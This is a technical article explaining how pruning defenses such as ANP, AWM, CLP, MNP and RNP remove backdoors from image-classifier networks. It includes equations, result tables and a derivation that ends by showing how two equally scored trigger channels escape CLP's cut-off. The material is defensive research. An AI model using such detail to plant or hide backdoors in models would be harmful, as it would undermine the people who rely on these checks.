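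A defender can't measure the attack success rate of the suspect model, so Wu and Wang advise her to plant a known backdoor, such as BadNets, in a model of her own, tune α on that model, and use the same value on the suspect one. In their tests, α had a similar effect on BadNets, Blended and clean-label backdoors, and the attack success rate stayed low until α passed about 0.5.

The advice assumes that her own model resembles the suspect one, because the budget does not carry over between architectures, as the failure on MobileNet-V2 at ε = 0.4 showed. Later researchers also retuned ANP when they used it for comparison. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) set ε to 0.3 for CIFAR-10, 0.4 for a German traffic sign dataset and 0.2 for Tiny ImageNet, where it also raised α to 0.3. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models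 by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) used a budget of 0.012, about a thirtieth of the original, for the adapter modules of vision-language models, which process images and text together.

### Adversarial Weight Masking and the ten-image case

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that ANP breaks down in two situations. The first is when the defender has only ten clean images, one per class. The perturbed model's errors then spread evenly across the classes, without the bias towards the target label that Wu and Wang had observed in backdoored models. The second is when the network is small. On a VGG with six convolutional layers, Chai and Chen could hardly find a pruning threshold that removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy, because each channel in so small a network serves several functions, and pruning it removes them all.

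Their method, Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM), keeps the contest between masks and a perturbation but changes what each of them acts on:

min over m ∈ [0, 1]^d of α · L(x; m ⊙ θ) + β · max over |Δ| ≤ τ of L(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ) + λ|m|.

Here θ denotes the network's d parameters, each of which has its own mask, so a channel can lose the weights that respond to the trigger and keep the rest. The perturbation Δ is a single pattern added to every image, and τ limits the sum of its absolute values. The penalty λ|m| pushes the masks toward zero. The finished network uses the masks without rounding them or applying a cut-off.

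The pattern Δ stands in for the unknown trigger. Chai and Chen concede that the search finds any pattern that causes misclassification, whether or not it resembles the attacker's. Their limit of τ = 1,000 is also generous, since 3,000 amounts to no limit for these images and one of the real triggers they tested adds up to about 115. Both update signs in the printed algorithm are reversed, so implementing it as written would weaken the pattern and raise the loss.

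Chai and Chen added their changes to ANP one at a time. The table averages their ten-image results on ResNet-18 over five attacks: BadNets, two versions of Trojan and two with invisible triggers. Before any defense, clean accuracy averaged 88.2%. Their attack success rate includes images of the target class, so a model without a backdoor would score about 10%.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
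|---|---|---|
| ANP | 60.5% | 36.5% |
| Masks and perturbation on single weights | 66.8% | 12.4% |
| Perturbed image in place of perturbed weights | 75.7% | 11.8% |
| Penalty on the masks added (full AWM) | 75.1% | 9.8% |

Chai and Chen introduced the image pattern because perturbing the network seemed to give no clue to the backdoor when data are so scarce. But moving from whole channels to single weights had already removed most of the backdoor while the method still perturbed the network rather than the image. The image pattern mainly improved clean accuracy. Ten images may therefore be enough for weight perturbation to find the backdoor, though not when it can only rescale whole channels.

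This success is surprising because AWM brings back the millions of unknowns that ANP was designed to avoid. Allowing the masks only to shrink existing weights seems to matter more than the number of masks. Even so, 13 points of accuracy is a large loss, and a defender with a few hundred images has less to gain from AWM. With 500 images and a BadNets backdoor in ResNet-18, ANP and AWM both removed the backdoor and finished within 0.2 points of each other in clean accuracy.

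The difference was larger on the small VGG, where ANP's clean accuracy was 49.81% and AWM's was 73.20% with 50 images and a BadNets backdoor. The gap was often smaller on MobileNet-V2, which also has few parameters but many more layers. For one backdoor on that network, ANP was a point more accurate than AWM but removed less of the attack. Chai and Chen suggest that a network's depth may matter more than its size for methods that prune whole channels.

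AWM is less useful for locating the backdoor, because it changes individual weights throughout the network and doesn't produce a list of channels. Its success on the VGG also suggests that in small networks a single channel can contribute to both the backdoor and the network's ordinary function.

### Working without labels

Both methods need the correct class of every clean image to compute their loss. *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2025) addresses the case where a defender has suitable images but no labels. Its method first reconstructs a likely trigger from the model and adds it to clean images. It then compares the network's internal features for pairs of images. Two clean images form a positive pair, whose features should be alike, and a clean image and a triggered one form a negative pair, whose features should differ.

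Training on these pairs, known as contrastive learning, pulls the clean and triggered features further apart. The method then prunes the roughly 1% of batch-normalization channels that respond most differently to the two kinds of pair. The defender needs to know only which images carry the reconstructed trigger, and she does because she added it herself.

A defender without the labels ANP needs could try using the suspect model's predictions instead, since the model classifies about 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Some of these labels would be wrong, and whether ANP still works with such errors would need to be tested.

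A drawback of Contrastive Neuron Pruning is that it depends on the reconstructed trigger. The method that Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* has a similar drawback. It keeps ANP's two-level structure, in which a mask learns to resist an adversary, but its inner problem builds candidate triggers using the inverse of the current mask instead of perturbing the weights. They argue that pruning is still worthwhile alongside the now dominant fine-tuning defenses because it is easier to interpret and works better with little data.

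Triggers are hardest to reconstruct when they change from image to image, as in the input-aware attack. Neural Cleanse failed against this attack on ResNet-18. ANP does not need to reconstruct the trigger, and it reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% with 500 labelled images.

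## Ranking channels from the weights alone

Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), by Zheng and colleagues, needs no clean images, whereas all the pruning methods described so far need at least a few. It computes a score for each channel from the weights and prunes the channels whose scores are unusually high for their layer.

### A bound for each channel

A function g is L-Lipschitz if its outputs for any two inputs x and x′ differ by at most L times as much as the inputs do:

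‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The smallest L that satisfies the inequality for all inputs is the function's Lipschitz constant. If x is a clean image and x′ is the same image with a checkerboard in the corner, the constant limits how far the checkerboard can move the output.

Zheng and colleagues treat each channel as a separate function, from the image to the channel's output, and look for channels with high Lipschitz constants. One would expect a backdoored network as a whole to have a high constant too, but they suggest that controlling the constant of the whole network may be too strict a condition.

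The exact constant of such a function is hard to compute, but an upper limit follows from taking the layers one at a time. For a single layer with weight matrix W, the bias doesn't matter because it cancels out of the difference between two outputs. The constant is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, which is called the spectral norm and written σ(W). A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. The factors of successive layers multiply: if one layer can at most double a difference and the next can at most triple it, together they can enlarge it at most six times. For channel k in layer l this gives

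Lipschitz constant of channel k ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1}),

where w_k holds the channel's own weights and W₁ to W_{l−1} are the matrices of the earlier layers. The right-hand side is the channel Lipschitz bound.

All the channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so CLP leaves out the product of the earlier norms and compares only the channels' own norms. For example, if the earlier norms multiply to 6 and two channels have norms of 1.5 and 4, their bounds are 9 and 24, and the second is larger by the same ratio with or without the 6. The derivation assumes a plain chain of layers. ResNet-18 has shortcuts, but these only change the size of the common factor, because all the channels of a convolution still receive the same input.

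Without the product, scores from different layers aren't comparable, so CLP ranks channels separately within each of ResNet-18's 20 convolutions. ANP's masks, however, can be sorted across the whole network.

### Computing the score

CLP first folds batch normalization into the convolution by multiplying each channel's kernel (its block of weights) by γ/s, where γ is the learned scale and s is the running standard deviation.

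Folding matters because normalization cancels the raw size of a kernel, so only the folded kernel shows how strongly the channel responds. Zheng and colleagues omit this step from their printed algorithm but explain in the text that they compute the bound from the combined weights.

The next step is to arrange the folded kernel as a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per filter position. In the last stage of ResNet-18, a 3×3 kernel over 512 input channels becomes a 512×9 matrix. The channel's score is the spectral norm of this matrix, that is, its largest singular value.

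For example, suppose a channel receives two input channels. Its kernel has a weight of 3 in the top left corner for the first, a weight of 4 in the centre for the second, and zeros elsewhere. The two rows are orthogonal because they have no non-zero position in common, so the singular values are the lengths of the rows, 3 and 4, and the spectral norm is 4. If γ is 0.5 and s is 0.25, folding multiplies the kernel by 0.5/0.25 = 2, and the score becomes 8.

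CLP prunes the channel if its score of 8 is far enough above the layer's average. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, CLP took 2.87 seconds to score and prune a ResNet-18 on a CPU, while ANP took 22 seconds on a GPU.

The score doesn't depend on the bias or on the shift β, so a strongly negative bias, which can hide a trigger detector from weight perturbation, doesn't hide it from CLP.

### How good the approximation is

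The score isn't strictly an upper bound. In the example just given, adding 0.6 to the input value under the weight of 3 and 0.8 to the value under the weight of 4 is a change of length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. It raises the channel's output at that position, before batch normalization, by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, although the spectral norm of the rearranged kernel is only 4.

The discrepancy comes from the rearrangement. A convolution applies its kernel at every position of the image, so its full matrix has one row for each position in the output. Zheng and colleagues explain that building this matrix takes a lot of time and memory. Like earlier researchers, they use the small matrix as an approximation, and they report acceptable results.

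They don't say how far apart the two norms can be, but the limits can be derived. The true norm is at least as large as the score and, for a 3×3 kernel, at most three times as large (the square root of nine, the number of positions). Two kernels with a single input channel illustrate the extremes. One has a weight of 1 in the centre and zeros around it, and the other has nine weights of 1/3. Both score 1. The first copies its input, so its true norm is also 1. The second raises its output by 3 wherever all nine values beneath it rise by 1, so its true norm is close to 3 on a large feature map.

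Two channels with the same true norm can therefore have scores that differ by a factor of up to three, which is enough to change their order within a layer. Only measurements on real networks could show how often this happens. The problem doesn't arise in the 1×1 shortcut convolutions, because the score of a kernel with a single position equals its true norm.

The bound in the formula has a different weakness. It can be far too high, because it is calculated as if every channel responded most to the change that the earlier layers amplify most. Suppose the earlier layers enlarge changes in direction A ten times and leave changes in direction B unchanged. One channel responds only to A, with a weight of 1, and another only to B, with a weight of 2. Their bounds are 10 and 20, but with no ReLU in between, their actual constants are 10 and 2. So even an exact ranking of the bounds can put the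 less sensitive channel first.

Xu and colleagues also object that CLP's derivation doesn't thoroughly explain how a channel's constant relates to the whole network's constant, on which the theory relies. The bound stops at the channel's own layer, so it can't show whether later layers use the channel's output.

### Comparing the bound with a known trigger

Zheng and colleagues checked the bound against a backdoor they had planted themselves, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack. They ran test images through the network with and without the trigger and measured how much each channel's output changed:

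trigger-activated change of channel k = average over images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(x with trigger)‖,

where F_k is the channel's feature map before the ReLU. A defender can't compute this quantity because she doesn't have the trigger.

They then plotted the bound against the trigger-activated change separately for each of the 20 convolutions and saw a strong correlation, though the paper gives no coefficient. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest when the trigger appeared, and most of these had abnormally high bounds. The bounds reach about 0.6 in the first convolution and about 30 in the last, which is another reason to compare channels only within a layer.

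Some correlation would be likely even without a backdoor. Doubling a channel's folded weights doubles both its bound and the change that any given patch causes in its output. Channels with large weights thus tend to respond more to everything, including a checkerboard that the network never learned as a trigger. As a control, researchers could paste the same checkerboard on the input images of a matching network that was never poisoned and draw the same plots. If the trend were equally strong there, it would be no evidence of a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

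The outlying channels are more informative than the overall trend. A channel that changes several times as much as its neighbours is a plausible trigger detector, and a high bound would help a defender find it. But the plots come from one network with one attack, so they can't show how the relationship varies between training runs or triggers. They also can't show that the outliers cause the attack to succeed. The pruning experiments are better evidence of that, because removing the channels with high bounds lowered the attack success rate.

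CLP calculates its score without a trigger, so the score isn't an estimate of the trigger-activated change. Later descriptions sometimes treat the correlation between the two as a definition. For example, BackdoorBench's *defense.clp*, a documentation page for one implementation of CLP, describes the method as pruning based on an estimate of that change.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen et al., 2026) used both the bound and the trigger-activated change to study ten attacks on four image datasets. One attack, DFBA, makes a good test because it places the backdoor in a known location, a single channel of each layer, without poisoning any training images. The resulting models stood out on both measures. This confirms that the bound can expose a backdoor concentrated in one channel, though ordinary training on poisoned images may not produce such a concentrated backdoor.

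Tajalli and colleagues also multiply the two quantities to find channels that score high on both. They interpret the bound as a measure of a channel's influence on later layers, but Zheng and colleagues' formula doesn't support this interpretation because it leaves those layers out. Computing the product requires the trigger, so researchers can use it to study a known backdoor, but defenders can't use it to look for an unknown one.

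### Quiet channels and batch normalization

Folding in the batch normalization may raise the scores of channels that activate only weakly on most training images. This is an inference from the factor γ/s, and Zheng and colleagues don't discuss it.

In an earlier example, a channel that responded only to the trigger, which was present in 4.5% of the training images, had a running standard deviation of about 0.21. Its score is 4.8 times that of a channel with the same kernel and γ but a standard deviation of 1. If only 0.5% of the images carried the trigger and training still produced the same kernel and γ, the standard deviation would be about 0.07 and the factor about 14.

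This would help CLP, because a trigger detector responds weakly to nearly all training images. But a channel that responds to a rare, legitimate feature in 4.5% of the images gets the same boost, and an almost useless channel whose raw output hardly varies does too, unless its γ is also small.

Such scores are accurate, because the finished network does multiply the channel's output by γ/s. The channel would respond strongly to an unusual input whether or not anyone had poisoned the training data. To find out how often such channels cause false alarms, one could compare the standard deviations of the highest-scoring channels in a backdoored model and in an otherwise identical model trained on clean data.

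The running statistics also depend on which images were last used to update them. During poisoned training, the triggered images keep the detector's standard deviation from falling to zero. Later updating the statistics on only clean images would shrink the standard deviation and raise the detector's score, without any change to the kernel.

### Large weights in useful channels

Research on model compression, which aims to shrink networks without losing accuracy, usually treats large weights as a reason to keep a channel. Sun (2024), in *Towards Better Structured Pruning Saliency by Reorganizing Convolution*, argues that the singular values of a suitably rearranged convolution matrix reliably indicate a channel's importance, and proposes three measures, including the spectral norm. Compression methods prune the channels with the lowest importance, while CLP prunes those with the highest scores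 in their layer. Both approaches can work if backdoor channels score well above even the most useful ordinary ones. If they don't in a given layer, CLP will prune channels that the network needs.

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, address this by comparing the length of each channel's kernel with the increase in the clean loss when they prune that channel. Their argument relies on weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks weights that have little effect on the loss. In a network trained this way, an ordinary channel with a large kernel should matter for clean images. A backdoor channel has extra weights for the trigger, so its kernel is larger than its contribution to clean accuracy would explain.

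In ResNet-18 models with six different backdoors, most backdoor channels had larger kernels than clean channels whose removal had the same effect on the clean loss. Some channels served both the clean task and the backdoor, since pruning them raised the loss on both clean and triggered images.

Their method, Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning (MNP), learns a mask for each channel, as ANP does, but without adversarial perturbation. It minimizes

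clean loss + λ · (sum over channels of mask × kernel length),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large kernel is expensive to keep, so its mask stays high only if clean accuracy depends on it. This was enough to remove simple backdoors such as BadNets and WaNet. Some more advanced attacks, however, leave backdoor channels with small kernels, which look like channels the network doesn't use.

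To expose backdoor channels, MNP first trains the network to perform worse on clean images while weight decay shrinks its weights. Ordinary channels shrink faster, so the backdoor channels become relatively large. MNP then learns one set of masks on this damaged network. A second set, with values between 1 and 2, identifies the channels that matter most for clean accuracy in the original network. MNP adds the two masks for each channel and prunes the channels with the lowest totals, 30 per model in the experiments.

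Li and colleagues tested MNP against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using 1% of the training images. Before pruning, every attack had a success rate of at least 97.8%. After pruning, the average was 4.0%. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, calculated from the paper's individual figures. The paper gives 2.19 points, but its stated average for the backdoored models doesn't match the ten values in the table.

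Li and colleagues also use this relationship to judge whether a model has a backdoor. They compute the rank correlation between kernel length and the effect on the clean loss, then compute it again after training the network to do worse on clean images. The correlation should weaken sharply in backdoored models but not in clean ones. MNP flags a model if the second correlation is no more than a fifth of the first. They report a detection rate of 98% across six attacks but give no separate false-alarm rate.

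Their measure uses the length of the kernel itself, without the factor γ/s, so two channels with the same effect on the next layer can have different kernel lengths. Weight decay may reduce this problem by keeping kernels at similar scales, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is less clear in networks with little regularization or incomplete training.

In *Clean and Compact*, Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) decompose a whole layer's weights into components. Each component combines several input or output channels and has a singular value that measures its strength. They standardize each singular value by subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then scale down the components whose standardized values exceed a threshold.

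In principle, this method could find a backdoor that CLP misses because the backdoor is spread over many channels. Suppose 100 channels each respond to the trigger's pattern with a strength of 0.1. None stands out, but together they form a component with a strength of √100 × 0.1 = 1. However, the method weakens combinations of channels and doesn't rank individual channels, which is a drawback for someone who wants to locate the backdoor.

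| Method | What it computes from the weights | What it changes | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | Spectral norm of each channel's folded kernel | Removes channels | None |
| MNP | Length of each channel's kernel, compared with the channel's effect on the clean loss | Removes channels | About 1% of the training images, with labels |
| Clean and Compact | Singular values of each layer's weights | Weakens components that combine channels, then fine-tunes | Synthetic images only |

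To test whether strong components carry the backdoor, Phan and colleagues varied the threshold in a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor. As they lowered it, the last convolutional layer's response to triggered images fell towards its response to clean images, while the clean response hardly changed. This is more direct evidence than Zheng and colleagues' scatter plots because Phan and colleagues altered the suspected components and observed the effect, but each result comes from a single model.

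Weakening the strong components didn't always remove the backdoor. It reduced the attack success rate to 1.5% for the input-aware attack and 3.0% for WaNet, but only to 14.3% for BadNets and 10.8% for Blended. Phan and colleagues therefore also fine-tune the repaired network's batch normalization layers on 5,120 synthetic images generated from that network, which brought all four rates below 5%. Fine-tuning alone left them at 79% or more. An important part of each backdoor was thus in the components with large singular values, but for BadNets and Blended some of it remained in components below the threshold or in the weakened ones above it.

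## Choosing the cut-off and counting the flagged channels

ANP gives every channel a mask and CLP gives every channel a score, but the defender still needs a cut-off to decide which channels to flag for pruning. The number of flagged channels depends on the backdoor, the cut-off, and the search that produced the masks or scores.

### Cutting by mask value or by fraction

A defender who has learned ANP's masks can prune either every channel whose mask is below a fixed value, such as Wu and Wang's 0.2, or a fixed fraction of the channels, such as the 5% with the lowest masks. Both rules prune channels in order from the lowest mask up, so they differ only in how many channels they remove.

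Wu and Wang compared pruning a fixed fraction of channels with pruning by a fixed mask-value cut-off on BadNets models with four architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2. No single fraction clearly suited all four. ResNet-18 lost its backdoor only after they had pruned 5% of the channels, while MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of clean accuracy once they pruned more than 5%. Any mask-value cut-off between 0.2 and 0.5 gave high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate on all four.

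They don't explain why this range works so widely, but the way ANP learns its masks suggests a reason. In their ResNet-18, a distinct group of masks fell to zero. If few masks end up between 0.2 and 0.5, moving the cut-off within that range hardly changes which channels the defender prunes. A mask value also has the same meaning in every network, since it is the factor by which ANP shrank the channel's weights, whereas a fixed fraction such as 5% of the channels may be more than a small network can spare.

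Some channels can still fall inside the range, such as the trigger detector from the earlier example if its mask settles at 0.32.

The choice of rule also affects what a defender can learn from the number of flagged channels. Pruning the lowest 5% removes about 240 channels from any ResNet-18, with or without a backdoor, whereas a fixed cut-off on the mask value at least allows the number to vary between models.

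The range from 0.2 to 0.5 applies only to ANP's masks. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes RNP, which first trains the network to fail on clean images and then learns masks that restore its clean accuracy. It prunes the channels with the lowest mask values from the original network. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor at different cut-offs.

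| RNP cut-off | Channels flagged | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

The RNP paper recommends a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.7, but on this model only the top of that range works. A defender who chose 0.5 would prune five channels, see almost no change in clean accuracy and leave the backdoor fully working.

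They also found that pruning by value did slightly better than pruning by fraction. The best cut-off removed 41 channels and left an attack success rate of 0.20%, while pruning 1% of the network removed 48 and left 0.47%. This is weak evidence for either rule, because the two stopping points differ by only seven channels.

### How many channels ANP flags

Wu and Wang also counted the flagged channels in the Blended experiment on budgets and gradient steps described earlier. Before pruning, the model had a clean accuracy of 94.82% and an attack success rate of 100%.

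| Budget ε | Steps per round | Channels flagged | Share of 4,810 | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 3.3% | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 3.9% | 13.40% | 93.07% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 4.9% | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 5.4% | 0.90% | 92.72% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 4.8% | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 5.0% | 1.30% | 94.07% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.8% | 5.30% | 93.57% |
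| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 6.2% | 31.34% | 94.28% |

The number of flagged channels rises with the number of steps at both budgets. At ε = 0.4, however, the attack success rate is higher after pruning 296 channels (31.34%) than after pruning 233 (0.46%).

The most likely explanation is that the larger set leaves out some backdoor channels that the smaller set includes. Wu and Wang don't report how far the two sets overlap, so this is an inference. The larger set may instead contain the whole smaller one, and pruning the extra channels may partly restore the attack. Something similar happened when they learned the masks in only 20 rounds. The attack success rate fell at first, then rose again after they had pruned more than 10% of the channels.

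The second explanation seems less likely here because clean accuracy stayed at 94.28%, so the extra pruning did little damage to the network. Many of the 296 channels may have contributed little to either the clean task or the backdoor.

The RNP researchers reran ANP on ResNet-18 with the same budget of 0.4 and the same number of clean images, but pruned far fewer channels than Wu and Wang. For Blended, they pruned 42 channels and reached an attack success rate of 0.50%, almost the same as Wu and Wang had reached by pruning 233. The rerun used a poisoning rate of 10% instead of 5%, so the models differed. The researchers also adjusted the cut-off for each model, aiming to lose about two points of clean accuracy, and tuned the defenses for each attack.

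Across twelve attacks, the rerun of ANP pruned 42 to 199 channels, or 0.9% to 4.1% of the network. The table lists eight of these attacks. Feature collision optimizes poisoned images so that their internal features resemble those of clean images from another class.

| Attack | Channels pruned by ANP | Attack success after ANP | Channels pruned by RNP | Attack success after RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
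| Blended | 42 (0.9%) | 0.50% | 28 (0.6%) | 0.33% |
| Input-aware | 69 (1.4%) | 9.20% | 59 (1.2%) | 15.24% |
| SIG | 88 (1.8%) | 1.19% | 73 (1.5%) | 0.43% |
| BadNets | 94 (2.0%) | 0.53% | 41 (0.9%) | 0.20% |
| Trojan | 96 (2.0%) | 1.00% | 48 (1.0%) | 2.23% |
| WaNet | 126 (2.6%) | 13.14% | 92 (1.9%) | 10.98% |
| Clean-label | 135 (2.8%) | 15.20% | 103 (2.1%) | 8.87% |
| Feature collision | 199 (4.1%) | 74.75% | 155 (3.2%) | 1.80% |

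The RNP paper concludes that complex attacks tend to create more backdoor channels. That may be true, but the paper's stopping rule could also explain the higher counts. If a defender keeps pruning until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, the number of pruned channels depends partly on how many low-ranked channels the network can lose before accuracy falls that far.

Feature collision is the clearest example of an attack where pruning many channels did not remove most of the backdoor. ANP pruned more channels for this attack than for any other but left most of the backdoor working. RNP pruned 44 fewer channels and removed nearly all of it, so the two methods must have pruned different channels.

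### Two convolutional channels or 150 fully connected units

Wu and Wang also tested whether the count depends on which part of the network ANP may prune. They planted a BadNets backdoor in a small classifier for the MNIST handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers with 48 channels in total, followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units. Clean accuracy was 99.34% and the attack success rate was 99.99%.

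| Where ANP could prune | Flagged | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers only | 2 of 48 (4.2%) | 0.43% | 99.04% |
| Fully connected layer only | 150 of 512 (29.3%) | 4.42% | 92.48% |
| Both | 8 of 560 (1.4%) | 0.32% | 99.22% |

Removing two channels from the second convolutional layer was enough to disable the backdoor. Removing 150 fully connected units left the attack success rate about ten times as high and lowered clean accuracy by almost seven points. The result was similar in a network with five fully connected layers and no convolutions, where ANP pruned 560 of the 2,000 neurons. This lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 1.93% and clean accuracy from 98.08% to 93.86%.

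Wu and Wang suggest that the neurons most closely related to a simple trigger tend to lie in the early layers. The way the layers are connected could also explain the difference. If one or two convolutional channels detect the trigger, hundreds of fully connected units may receive their output, mixed with information about the digit. The defender can then block the trigger signal by removing those channels, or by removing many more units in later layers, which also makes the network worse at classifying clean images.

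Early layers aren't always the best place to prune. When RNP restricted its masks to a single stage of a ResNet-18 backdoored with BadNets, the last of the four stages gave the best result.

| Where RNP could prune | Channels flagged | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 56 | 9.98% | 73.37% |
| Stage 2 | 67 | 9.40% | 88.60% |
| Stage 3 | 62 | 9.01% | 93.10% |
| Stage 4 | 55 | 6.50% | 93.61% |
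| All stages | 41 | 0.20% | 92.22% |

RNP flagged fewer channels when applied to the whole network than when restricted to any single stage. The count therefore depends on where pruning is allowed, even for the same backdoor and method.

### Flagged channels and backdoor channels

ANP flagging 233 channels doesn't show that all 233 carry the backdoor. In the MNIST network, ANP flagged eight neurons when it could prune every layer, although removing two was enough. Some of the eight may have been unnecessary, or they may have formed another route to the same result. Wu and Wang don't report, for comparison, how many channels ANP flags in an otherwise identical network that was never poisoned.

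The cut-off can also miss channels that carry the backdoor. This must have happened wherever much of the attack survived pruning, as with feature collision.

The effect of pruning a channel also depends on which others have already been pruned. Suppose that 30 channels respond to the trigger and any ten of them are enough to change the prediction. A defender could remove 20 without much effect, and the attack would then fail when she removed the 21st, even though that channel contributes no more than the others. The RNP results show a similarly sudden drop, from an attack success rate of 81% after 23 channels were pruned to 0.2% after 41. The last 18 channels may not be the main carriers of the backdoor, even though pruning them completed its removal.

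A researcher who has the trigger can test a channel directly by pruning it alone and measuring the loss on clean and triggered images. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) reports this test for a backdoored ResNet-18 and, like Li and colleagues' study of kernel length, finds some channels that serve both the clean task and the backdoor. The paper warns against adding up the individual effects, because pruning several channels together has a nonlinear effect.

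### CLP's cut-off

CLP sets a separate cut-off for each convolution, using the scores of the channels in it. If the convolution has K channels with scores σ₁ to σ_K, CLP flags channel k when

σ_k > μ + u · s,

where μ is the mean of the K scores and s is their standard deviation:

s = √( (1/K) · Σ (σ_k − μ)² ).

The defender chooses only u, the number of standard deviations above the mean. Zheng and colleagues use u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet. They point out that such a cut-off is a common way to separate outliers in a normal distribution.

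If the scores of an unpoisoned network were normally distributed, about 0.135% of them would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so at u = 3 CLP would flag six or seven of the 4,800 convolutional channels in ResNet-18 with no backdoor present. At u = 5 it would almost never flag any. Real scores may not be normally distributed, and a longer upper tail would produce more false alarms.

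The scores may not fall into two groups. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of backdoor defenses, notes that the channels in Zheng and colleagues' plots form no distinct clusters and that most of them respond to the trigger at least a little. In that case, no cut-off can cleanly separate backdoor channels from ordinary ones. The survey concludes that pruning may not be the most effective strategy.

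Zheng and colleagues tested values of u from 10 down to 0. As u decreased, the attack success rate usually fell to near zero well before clean accuracy began to drop, and any value between those two points worked well. For the Blended attack, values from 3 to 5 all worked. The range was narrowest for the clean-label attack, possibly because that model's backdoor channels had lower bounds, but u = 3 still gave an acceptable result.

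They attribute the collapse near u = 0 to the pruning of nearly all channels. However, the rule at u = 0 removes only the channels that score above their layer's average. If the scores were symmetric, that would be about half the channels, which is more than enough to ruin the classifier.

The best value also depends on the architecture. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it was about 9 for VGG-16, but that value didn't work for the other networks. A wider range of values generally worked for VGG and SENet models than for ResNets. Zheng and colleagues recommend values between 3 and 4 for general use. They found these ranges by plotting attack success, which a defender without the trigger can't do.

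*MARS* (2025), which presents a defense for models that many participants train jointly, criticizes this kind of cut-off as imprecise because a low one reduces clean accuracy and a high one leaves the backdoor in place. ANP has the same trade-off, but a defender using it has clean images and can at least check accuracy. A defender who needs CLP because she has no images can't check accuracy or whether the backdoor remains.

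### A ceiling on the number CLP can flag

CLP computes its cut-off from the same scores that the cut-off divides, which limits how many channels it can flag. A few very high scores raise the mean and the standard deviation, and therefore the cut-off. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the fraction of a distribution that can lie far above its mean, gives the exact limit.

Suppose CLP flags a share p of a layer's channels, and let a be the average distance of their scores above the layer's mean. Every flagged score is more than u · s above the mean, so a > u · s. The distances of all the scores from the mean must add up to zero, so the other channels lie below it by an average of

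p · a / (1 − p).

Scores that vary within either group only add to the variance. The variance of the whole layer is therefore at least

s² ≥ p · a² + (1 − p) · (p · a / (1 − p))² = a² · p / (1 − p).

Since a > u · s, this gives s² > u² · s² · p / (1 − p). Dividing by s² and rearranging leaves

p < 1 / (1 + u²).

CLP therefore flags less than 10% of a layer's channels at u = 3 and less than 1/26 (about 3.8%) at u = 5, whether or not the scores are normally distributed. These limits still hold if the software divides by K − 1 instead of K when it computes the standard deviation, as many programs do, because this raises the cut-off slightly.

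ResNet-18 has five convolutions of each width, including those in the shortcuts, so the limits for the whole network follow by addition.

| Channels per convolution | Number of convolutions | Most CLP can flag in each, u = 3 | Most CLP can flag in each, u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 128 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| 256 | 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 512 | 5 | 51 | 19 |
| Whole network (4,800) | 20 | 470 (9.8%) | 170 (3.5%) |

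The same calculation limits how many channels CLP can flag in VGG-16. At u = 9, CLP can flag less than 1/82 of a layer's channels, so it can't flag any in a layer with 82 or fewer. The standard VGG-16 has 64 channels in each of its first two convolutional layers, so CLP can't flag any there. Across the other eleven, it can flag at most 47 of the network's 4,224 channels. If u = 9 removes the BadNets backdoor from this network, pruning about 1% of the channels is enough.

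A layer with 16 channels shows how the ceiling can protect a backdoor. Suppose fifteen channels score 1.0 and one trigger detector scores 2.5. The mean is 1.094 and the standard deviation 0.363, so the detector lies

(2.5 − 1.094) / 0.363 = 3.87

standard deviations above the mean, and CLP flags it at u = 3. Now suppose two detectors score 2.5 and fourteen channels score 1.0. The mean rises to 1.188 and the standard deviation to 0.496, so each detector lies only 2.65 standard deviations out. The cut-off is now 2.68, and CLP flags neither of them.

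Raising the two detectors' scores wouldn't get them flagged. If m channels share one high score and the other K − m share a lower one, the high scores always lie √((K − m)/m) standard deviations above the mean. With m = 2 and K = 16, this is √7, or about 2.65, whether the detectors score 2.5 or 250.

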